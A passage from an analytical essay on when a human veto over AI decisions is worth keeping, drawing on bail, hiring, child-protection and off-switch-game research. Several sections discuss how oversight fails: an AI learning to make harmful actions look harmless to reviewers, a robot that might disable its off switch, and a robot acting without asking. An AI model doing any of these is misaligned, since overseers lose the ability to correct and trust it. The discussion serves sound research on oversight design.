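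The court assigned its 62 judges to cases almost at random within each shift, and some judges released far more people than others. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 13.8% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release would have committed misconduct if judges had released them all. Without an estimate of this kind, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what the researchers assumed about detained defendants.

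These figures allow a rough estimate of the veto ratio. If 13.8% of the 31,992 people recommended for release would have committed misconduct, the judges released about 4,070 of those 4,400 or so people and detained roughly 350. The judges detained 3,784 people in total, and detaining that many at random would have stopped about 520 who would have committed misconduct. The catch rate is therefore about 8%, the false-veto rate about 12.5% and the veto ratio about 0.6. The estimate is imprecise, and one standard error in either direction would put the ratio at about 0.2 or 1.1. But a ratio below 1 would mean that the veto is not the best policy at any cost ratio.

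The study's main comparison covers overrides in both directions. It compares the misconduct rate under each judge with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Because the release rates match, the comparison measures only the ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones, not differences in strictness. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release, although the second figure has a standard error of 14 points. The study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result.

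Each person detained, rightly or wrongly, also loses about $30,000 in earnings and benefits, based on the study's estimates, while an average instance of misconduct costs about $9,000. On those figures, detaining someone costs more than the misconduct it prevents, even if the misconduct was certain to happen. However, the researchers used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, so they valued every violent crime, including murder, at the cost of an assault. A judge who could recognise the few defendants likely to kill someone might still do much more good than harm by detaining them.

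### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

Less skilled judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, although the address did little to predict misconduct. The gap was about 3 points for more skilled judges, who also set cash bail less often and required treatment for drug or alcohol problems more often. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the more skilled ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

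The two groups also reacted differently to irrelevant events. After less skilled judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The more skilled judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate among those released. In signal detection terms, the less skilled judges temporarily lowered their cut-off for refusing release, although the new defendants were no more dangerous than before.

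An organisation could try to give the veto only to reviewers who use it well. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences were not just luck. But the researchers couldn't reliably rate individual judges, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. Years of experience and a law degree didn't predict skill. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

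The fear of blame can also influence judges' refusals. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient, perhaps because they expected less blame if the defendant then committed a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but this made little difference to defendants' misconduct.

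### A judge who did better than the tool

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases in which a judge could either require cash bail or release the defendant on a promise to return. A risk-assessment tool recommended one or the other, and the researchers randomly decided whether the judge saw its recommendation.

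Here the action is cash bail, so the judge vetoed it by releasing someone for whom the tool recommended it. When shown the recommendation, the judge did this in 162 of 335 cases, or 48%. Following the tool every time would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would have behaved well without it. The judge's decisions were also significantly more accurate overall than the tool's when the outcome measured was a missed court date or a new violent crime.

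Part of this advantage may come from leniency rather than better judgment. When the judge saw the recommendations, the tool recommended cash bail in 35% of cases and the judge imposed it in 26%. Only about 5% of cases involved a new violent crime, so if violence is the only concern, most of the tool's cash bail recommendations must have been wrong. The county might have gained as much by making the tool more lenient. The bail study in the mid-Atlantic city ruled out this kind of advantage by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

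Showing the judge the recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy. The trial used random assignment to deal with the missing outcomes. Both groups of defendants should include the same share of people who would behave well if released, so if the judge released a larger share of them in one group, the share who had to post cash bail unnecessarily must be smaller by the same amount. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a large language model, which did worse, although results from a model available in 2024 are weak evidence about current ones.

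Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider research on courts and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. He calls for more work on how judges decide when their information is noisy.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An earlier version covers 131 of the firms' locations and estimates that the test made new workers stay in the job about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who went against the test's recommendations more often hired worse workers on average.

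But according to the news report *Who's better at making hiring decisions job tests or managers* (2015), the researchers looked at whether managers overruled low test results to hire someone. These managers were starting actions that the test had advised against, as under the OR rule, so they were mostly not using a veto. Turning down an applicant with a high score would have been a veto, but nobody knows how long the rejected applicant would have stayed, so the study gives no veto ratio.

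The hiring study is still evidence about the judgment that goes into a veto. Hoffman thinks managers are overconfident about what they can learn about an applicant for themselves. A manager who wrongly trusts a good impression could just as easily trust a bad one. But length of employment is only one measure of a good worker, so a manager who cared more about something else might have been right to overrule the test.

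### Why average accuracy doesn't settle the matter

In laboratory experiments, people who are less accurate than an AI usually reduce its accuracy when they have the final say. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better or worse humans and AI did together than the better of the two did alone.

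| Experiments | Effect of combining humans and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |

In one of the experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people working alone with 55%. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

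This is bad news for weak reviewers, but it doesn't show that a weak veto loses value. The meta-analysis pools average performance and doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Suppose a website checks 1,000 hotel reviews. At the accuracies above, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes and the AI with a human would make 310. The experiment's results by type of error might have looked like this invented split:

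| Who decides | Fake reviews published | Genuine reviews blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 135 | 135 | 270 |
| AI with a human | 60 | 250 | 310 |

The human blocks 75 fake reviews and another 115 genuine ones. If publishing a fake review does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as blocking a genuine one, the website should keep the human despite the lower accuracy. If blocking a genuine review does more harm than publishing a fake one, the human would be even worse than the accuracy figures suggest.

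People also had more power than a veto in over 95% of the systems. They saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so they could overrule the AI in either direction. With only a veto, they couldn't have approved anything the AI had refused, which would have prevented the mistakes they made that way but also any improvements. The results varied widely between experiments, and showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. That is a reason to test whether a risk estimate helps reviewers before relying on one.

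### When the score itself was wrong

The judges and hiring managers mostly disagreed with tools that worked as designed, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault gave child-protection workers the wrong scores. The workers decided whether to investigate hotline calls about possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, an algorithm gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the most serious cases for a "mandatory" investigation, which workers could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. For over a year, some of the data behind the scores were wrong, often because the system reported a zero instead of the true value.

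De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Workers refused 34% of the investigations flagged as mandatory, and 43% of those that the correct score would not have flagged. They must therefore have refused less than 34% of the correctly flagged cases, which puts the veto ratio above about 1.3. If a quarter of the flags were wrong, for example, the ratio would be about 1.4.

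That alone would not justify a veto. Failing to investigate real abuse is usually much worse than investigating a family unnecessarily, so R is probably below 1. Even at R = 1, if a quarter of the flags were wrong, the veto would need a ratio above 3. But the county investigated as many cases as its staff could handle, so refusing one investigation could free staff for another. Some refusals also had good reasons that the score didn't cover, such as a recent investigation of the same family. "Wrong" here means different from the corrected score, which is only a prediction.

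The workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the families they investigated in that range, more than half of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed risk of a child being removed from home was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate a high-risk case as when the system flagged it correctly.

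This is the clearest evidence that people can correct the mistakes of a tool that usually helps them. The tool seems to have improved the workers' choices overall, since the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21% after they began using it. When it failed, the workers didn't follow it blindly. They could hear the call and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well.

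But the workers caught those cases by starting investigations that the score didn't recommend, which a veto doesn't allow. An organisation that copied the county's system but gave its staff only a veto would lose the most impressive part of the result. The equivalent success for a human veto over an AI would be a reviewer checking the original records and blocking harmful actions that a fault had made look safe.

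People don't always resist when a system changes for the worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that American immigration officers used to decide whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. It recommended detention much more often after that, but officers were only slightly more likely to overrule it. Their supervisors also became more likely to reverse the officers' decisions to release someone, which weakened the officers' veto.

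### Refusing for a reason the AI doesn't have

A veto that loses value when the AI is working normally can still be worth keeping as protection against faults. At R = 10, the human in the running example loses 195B per 10,000 actions. Suppose a fault raises the harmful share of the AI's approvals from 1% to 10%, while the human's catch rate and false-veto rate stay the same. The human would then stop 300 harmful actions and block 450 good ones, for a gain of 2,550B. The veto would be worth having if such faults affected more than about 7% of the AI's approvals. But if the human relied on the same faulty database as the AI, the catch rate could fall during the fault, when more of the approvals are harmful.

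The reason for a refusal matters on ordinary days too. Suppose the human in the running example refuses 45 actions because of a specific fact the AI didn't have, such as a cancelled contract, and 25 of those actions are harmful. The human refuses the other 480 because of a general feeling that something looks wrong, and only five of those are harmful.

| Basis for the refusal | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions blocked | Value at R = 10 | Value at R = 20 |
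|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact the AI lacked | 25 | 20 | +230B | +480B |
| A general impression | 5 | 475 | −425B | −375B |
| All refusals | 30 | 495 | −195B | +105B |

If the organisation accepted only refusals based on such facts, the veto would be worth having at R = 10, and its gain would be more than four times as large at R = 20. These numbers are invented, but they fit the difference between judges who overrule a working tool out of habit and hotline workers who can see that the score doesn't match the family's records.

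Requiring a new fact for each refusal is not enough, because the less skilled bail judges also relied on facts that the algorithm lacked. One such fact was a defendant's out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. The organisation would also have to record the reasons for refusals and check which ones predict harm. It would face the selection problem again, because if a reason always leads to a refusal, there are no outcomes to check it against.

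## How does a veto change the behaviour of the reviewer and the AI?

The calculations so far mostly treat the harmful share, the catch rate and the false-veto rate as fixed. But a reviewer who hardly ever finds anything wrong may stop looking closely, and people may build an AI less carefully if they know someone else will check its work. Even modest changes can matter, because a weak veto adds little value to begin with. At R = 20, the veto in the running example adds 105B to actions already worth 7,900B.

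### People miss what they rarely see

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials had one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists have since found this "low-prevalence effect" in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

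Real targets are often rarer still, appearing in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may explain only part of those figures. An organisation that tested its reviewers on a set of actions, half of them harmful, could greatly overestimate the share of harmful actions they would catch at work.

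Whether the extra misses make a veto worse depends on why they happen. People may require stronger evidence before reporting a target because they expect fewer targets, which is partly sensible. They may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people's attention as they searched for common or rare targets, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention.

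The table applies both explanations to 10,000 AI-approved actions, 100 of them harmful. The reviewer starts with Wolfe's 93% catch rate and an assumed 7% false-veto rate, and the catch rate then falls to 70%. The calculation for the higher cut-off assumes normally distributed evidence. In the last row, the reviewer approves about a quarter of the actions without looking.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions blocked | Change in value at R = 20 |
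|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 93 | 693 | +1,167B |
| Higher cut-off | 70 | 75 | +1,325B |
| Lapses of attention | 70 | 522 | +878B |

The higher cut-off improves the veto at R = 20, because it prevents so many good actions from being blocked, but makes the veto worse above about R = 27. Lapses of attention reduce the value of any veto that was worth having. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which could have been due to either a higher cut-off or lapses of attention.

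The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy, mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, helped people find more rare targets. It also caused more false alarms. If such bursts raised the catch rate in the running example from 30% to 40% and the false-veto rate from 5% to 8%, the veto's gain at R = 20 would fall from 105B to 8B.

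Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets had different rewards. But a target's frequency still affected their performance more than its reward did.

### What it costs to keep people looking

Employers face a related problem even when a reviewer is fully able to stay attentive. Bastani and Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that a better AI makes it more expensive to keep people vigilant. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this claim in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

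In their model, an AI gives a worker an answer, and the worker decides how hard to check it. The employer can't see this effort, only whether the final answer is correct. More effort makes the worker more likely to catch an error, but each extra bit of effort is harder and achieves less than the one before. The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the worker misses it. The probability of this is h(1 − c), where h is now the AI's error rate and c is the probability that the worker catches an error.

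Suppose that achieving a catch rate of c costs the worker effort worth c² dollars per answer, so catching 30% of errors costs 9 cents. If the employer pays w for each correct answer, the worker's average gain is

w(1 − h + hc) − c².

The worker will increase the catch rate c until wh = 2c, where w is the pay per correct answer and h is the AI's error rate. To keep the catch rate at 30%, the employer must therefore pay w = 0.6/h. That is $6 per correct answer if the AI errs 10% of the time, $60 if it errs 1% of the time and $600 if it errs 0.1% of the time. Nearly all of this money rewards answers that the AI would have got right anyway.

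Yin and colleagues prove that any payment proportional to accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/h. A different formula, such as a bonus for a perfect month, might slow the growth, but any payment based only on whether the final answers are correct must still rise without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions about pay. One is that the employer can't fine the worker. With fines allowed, a salary of 51 cents per answer and a $60 fine for each missed error would produce the same effort at h = 1%, and the employer would pay an average of only 9 cents per answer after fines. But few people would accept a job in which one mistake could cost them more than 100 times their pay for the task.

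The other assumption is that the employer can't pay reviewers for each error they catch. A $60 bounty for each real error would also keep the catch rate at 30%, at an average cost of 18 cents per answer. If the error rate fell tenfold, the bounty would have to rise tenfold, but the average cost would stay the same. A bounty could work when someone can confirm each catch, as with a bug in a program. It is harder to use with a veto, because nobody sees what a refused action would have done, and a reviewer paid for catches has a reason to refuse too much.

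Yin and colleagues propose planting errors the employer already knows about. If 2% of the answers contain a planted error, a $30 bonus for each one caught gives the worker the same incentive and again costs about 18 cents per answer. The bonus doesn't depend on how often the AI makes real mistakes. The worker must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

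Even 18 cents may be more than a weak veto is worth. If a good action gains $10, the veto in the running example is worth about 10 cents per action at R = 20 and about $1 at R = 50. The model also leaves out false vetoes, since its workers never spoil a correct answer. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated workers who respond perfectly to incentives, and real people may do worse. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases with known cancers made screening no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

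Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, says companies might rationally respond to the paradox by limiting or delaying their use of AI, letting it work unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It advises companies to reward oversight explicitly instead of relying on professional pride, and to use AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. If the AI made 100 errors in 10,000 answers and 90 of them fell in a recognisable group of 1,000, the reward needed for checking that group would be less than $7 per correct answer instead of $60.

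The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Cachon also suggests making inspection faster and easier. In the example above, halving the effort needed to reach each catch rate would halve the reward. The article also describes Alex Moehring's finding that radiologists with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Moehring thinks a slightly weaker AI could sometimes help radiologists more if it used information they didn't already have.

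### When each check relies on the other

A second check can also make the first one worse, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Backups can fail for the same reason as the system they protect, and people may do less because they expect others to do the work. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

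Suppose two people each catch 30% of harmful actions when working alone, and either may refuse an action. If their errors are independent and they keep up their effort, together they will catch 51%. But if each relaxes and catches only 15%, together they will catch about 28%, which is less than one careful person would catch alone, and their wages will cost twice as much.

An AI's developers might relax in the same way, by testing the AI less or letting it propose more doubtful actions. At R = 20, the veto in the running example would become worthless if this raised the number of harmful actions among the AI's 10,000 approvals from 100 to 107. At R = 50, the veto would become worthless at about 128. Above 143, more harmful actions would go ahead with the veto than without it, because the human would stop only 30% of the harmful actions.

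The AI may also change if its developers train it on the human's decisions. To avoid refusals, it might learn to stop proposing harmful actions, which would be useful, or to make them look harmless. Lang and colleagues (2024) showed that an AI trained on feedback from people who see only part of its work can learn to present flawed work as good. If 20 of the 30 harmful actions the human used to stop now got through, the R needed to break even would triple, even though the human was as careful as before.

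### Approving against your own evidence

Conscientious reviewers may also approve actions that they personally think are harmful. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found a reason for this in *Convicting the Innocent*, their study of juries that must be unanimous to convict. The same reason applies when several people must all approve an action.

Suppose three reviewers must all approve an action. Good and harmful actions are equally common and have equal stakes, and each reviewer has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. If one reviewer's evidence suggests harm, their vote matters only if the other two approve, because otherwise the action is already blocked. If the other two are voting according to their evidence, two pieces of evidence favour the action and one opposes it, so there is a 70% chance that it is good and the reviewer should approve it.

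But if everyone approved regardless of their evidence, a reviewer would learn nothing from the others' approvals. In equilibrium, reviewers whose evidence suggests harm approve only some of the time. The table compares this behaviour with honest voting.

| Reviewers | Approvals against own evidence | Harmful actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, voting honestly | 0% | 2.7% | 66% |
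| Three, voting strategically | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| Six, voting honestly | 0% | 0.07% | 88% |
| Six, voting strategically | 65% | 19% | 49% |

Adding three more strategic reviewers lets more harmful actions through. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that, as a jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent person approaches zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

With three reviewers, though, strategic approval cuts the average error rate from 34% to 32%, because honest voting blocks so many good actions. The problem is requiring unanimity when both kinds of error are equally bad. One reviewer deciding alone would be wrong only 30% of the time, and a majority vote of three only 22%.

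Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Groups of three or six people voted on which of two jars was in use, after each person had privately drawn a ball that matched the right jar 70% of the time. When conviction required a unanimous vote, people voted to "convict" against their own evidence about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The first figure is close to the theory's prediction of 31%, but the second is well below its prediction of 65%. At the observed rates, if people voted independently, enlarging the group from three to six would still reduce the chance of convicting the innocent from about 17% to about 7%.

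Real jurors can also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues that jurors with similar aims then have good reason to share their evidence honestly. Once they have, no one has to guess what the other votes mean. Guarnaschelli and colleagues let some groups hold a non-binding vote first, and most people used it to reveal what they had seen.

A human with a veto over one AI knows that the AI has already approved the action, and is right to treat this as evidence of safety. But the AI's developers may have made it more lenient because a human will check its approvals. The human could then trust the AI and approve a doubtful action that it would have rejected if no human were checking. Telling the human how the AI's cut-off for approval has changed, and what evidence the AI used, would reduce this risk.

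### When would an AI choose to ask?

So far the AI has had to get approval. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider whether an AI that could avoid human control would choose to accept it. In their model, a robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait for a human to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure how good or bad the action would be.

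If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting, because the human will stop the action only when it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm, because the robot learns about what the human wants without losing any good actions.

A human who makes mistakes may also stop good actions. Suppose a good action gains 1, a harmful one loses 5, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose also that the human has the usual catch rate of 30% and false-veto rate of 5%.

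| AI's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.906 | Act |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.505 | Ask |
| 20% | −0.20 | 0.06 | Ask |
| 25% | −0.50 | −0.16 | Switch off |

At a 10% chance of harm, the human's refusals would save 0.1 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.15 on average and lose 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so asking is better by 0.105. At 1%, they would save only 0.015 and lose about 0.05. The AI should ask when its estimate of the risk is between about 3.2% and 21.3%. The lower limit comes from the earlier break-even inequality, with the AI's estimate in place of the true harmful share.

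A confident AI expects no benefit from asking, because it predicts that nearly every action the human blocks will be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about an action's value will defer to a human only if the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

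They also give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of asking = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled).

Responsiveness is how sharply, on average, the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value. Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 1, and the human sees its true value with a random error whose standard deviation is 2. If the robot's uncertainty about the value also has a standard deviation of 2, asking is better than acting by about 0.17. If that standard deviation is only 0.5, asking is worse by about 0.27. The results differ only because the robot is more confident in the second case, since the human is equally good in both.

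### Why people may still want a binding veto

The AI could be overconfident. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% when the true figure is 10%, it will act without asking and lose 0.105 per action compared with asking. If its estimate is right, a binding veto loses only 0.0345 per action. The veto is therefore worth having if there is more than about a 25% chance that the AI is this overconfident.

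People can't rely on the AI to make that correction itself. If it had allowed for a 25% chance that its estimate was ten times too low, its overall estimate would have been above 3.2% and it would have asked. A binding veto is useful when people have doubts about the AI that the AI doesn't share. They can test those doubts by checking how often actions the AI rated as 1% risks caused harm. About 90 such actions in a row without harm would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 3.2%.

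Making the AI doubt everything is not a good alternative, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt makes it more willing to accept control but worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledge that their robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the off switch. If it could learn in other ways, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

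*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumptions about normal distributions and particular kinds of human error. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot believes and whatever errors the human makes. But the result doesn't help if the robot's beliefs are wrong, because the robot would calculate the statistics from those beliefs.

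### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may be right not to ask the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and the AI has the same aims.

In one example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

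| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The user can't tell the older code from the newer code, so the veto on version 1.0 also blocks the older code, which would have worked there. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75.

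If the AI could say which kind of code it had, the user would approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the human can safely make every decision when the AI can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the human more information, or letting the AI send only a limited message, can sometimes mean that the AI does best by asking less often.

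*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a failure that could affect any veto. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the grab is dangerous and would lose 840, and a 70% chance that it is safe and would gain 430. The expected gain is 49, so the operator would allow the grab even if the robot asked. But the robot has detected a broken shelf bracket that makes the grab dangerous. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the operator's decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the shelf collapses.

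If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, a request would be enough to stop the grab. Under conjunctive approval the robot must ask about every action, so a request is not a sign of danger. The operator would approve all the robot's proposals, including the dangerous ones, unless the robot also reported what it had found.

Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), which studies a series of decisions instead of one. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the human is no worse off whenever the AI benefits from acting instead of asking.

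The result depends heavily on two conditions. The AI's and the human's incentives must follow a shared measure of value, and the human must not gain separately from being asked more often. The simplest way to meet both is to give the AI and the human the same rewards, but then whatever benefits the AI benefits the human by definition.

They tested the idea on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. However, the "human" was another language model, and both models learned from rewards that penalised risky steps and unnecessary checks. In a second test, on a simulated grid with patches of lava, the human was weak in that it chose at random among safe moves, but it always recognised danger, whereas the human in the running example misses 70% of it.

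The guarantee also weakens quickly if the AI's aims differ from the human's. Suppose each one's reward includes a private part of up to 0.01 per step, and both value a reward one step later at 99% of the same reward now. If the AI then benefits from switching from asking to acting, Overman and Bayati's formula allows the human's total reward to fall by as much as 4, or 400 times the maximum private part. The human in their model can't prevent this, because Overman and Bayati deliberately left out the power to stop an AI that doesn't ask.

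## Which actions should need a human's approval?

An organisation can require human approval for only some of an AI's actions. Suppose an AI approves 9,900 routine actions and 100 grave ones. A good action gains B in either group, but a harmful routine action loses 2B and a harmful grave one loses 100B. In both groups, 1% of the actions are harmful, and the human vetoes the usual 30% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones.

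| Actions the human reviews | Loss prevented | Value blocked | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 routine actions | 59B | 490B | −431B |
| 100 grave actions | 30B | 5B | +25B |
| All 10,000 | 89B | 495B | −406B |

Reviewing only the grave actions gains about 25B, while reviewing every action loses about 406B. The average harmful action loses about 3B, far below the 16.5B at which the veto breaks even, so an organisation that looked only at the average would review nothing and miss the 25B gain.

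### Three choices for each class of action

For each class of action, the organisation should estimate the harmful share h and the cost ratio R, and measure c and f on actions the AI has approved. If reviews are free, human approval is the best policy when R is in the range worked out earlier, from (1 − h)f/(hc) to (1 − h)(1 − f)/(h(1 − c)). When R is below this range, the AI should act alone, and when R is above it, the AI shouldn't act at all if the organisation can avoid it. The table applies this to three invented classes of action, all reviewed by the same human.

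| Class of action | h | R | Range of R for human approval | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering supplies | 1% | 2 | 16.5 to 134 | AI acts alone |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 1% | 100 | 16.5 to 134 | Human approval |
| Deleting customer records | 5% | 100 | 3.2 to 26 | No AI action |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar system, in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a human. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The AI's error rate matters too. The last two classes in the table have the same cost ratio but need different policies, because the AI makes more mistakes when deleting records.

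Anthropic also treats some of Claude Code's actions differently. It designed the automatic classifier never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. It also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If 1% of those changes were harmful, and users were no better than Anthropic's testers at catching harmful actions the classifier allows, this review would be worthwhile only if R were above 57. Deleting a company's live database could easily do that much harm.

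Organisations often require approval for actions above a set amount of money. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, gives the example of an agent that needs approval for large payments in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Suppose that paying a genuine invoice on time gains a company $20, that paying a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and that 1% of the invoices the AI approves are fraudulent, whatever their size. If each review costs $2, the company should require approval above about $1,000. Above about $2,400, even payments approved by both the AI and the human would lose money on average, so the company needs a better check, such as phoning the supplier.

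The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. Reviewing a grave action in the mixed stream gains 0.25B on average, and reviewing a routine one loses about 0.04B, so a group of actions is worth reviewing if at least 15% of them are grave. But the organisation has to sort individual actions, not whole tasks, because a routine task can include a grave action. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

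Some actions need a person's approval whatever their expected value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares acting, asking and doing nothing by their expected benefits, minus the harm from interruptions and mistakes. But it treats authorisation as a requirement that no benefit can outweigh. An AI that is sure a customer would like a new sofa still needs the customer's permission to buy it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, since people can't approve every action in a long chain. At R = 100, the veto in the mixed stream stops being worthwhile once the harmful share of grave actions falls below about 0.17%. It would take about 1,800 grave actions without harm to show with 95% confidence that the share is that low, and a clean record on routine actions wouldn't count. Only one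 action in 100 is grave, so the AI would have to approve about 180,000 actions to reach that number.

### Measuring a reviewer when harm is rare

It is easiest to start with the actions the human refused. In the running example there are 525, and careful investigation, such as calling the supplier named on each invoice, might show that 30 were harmful and 495 were good. Dividing 495 by 30 gives 16.5, so the veto breaks even when allowing a harmful action is 16.5 times as bad as blocking a good one. The organisation doesn't need to know h, c or f to calculate this.

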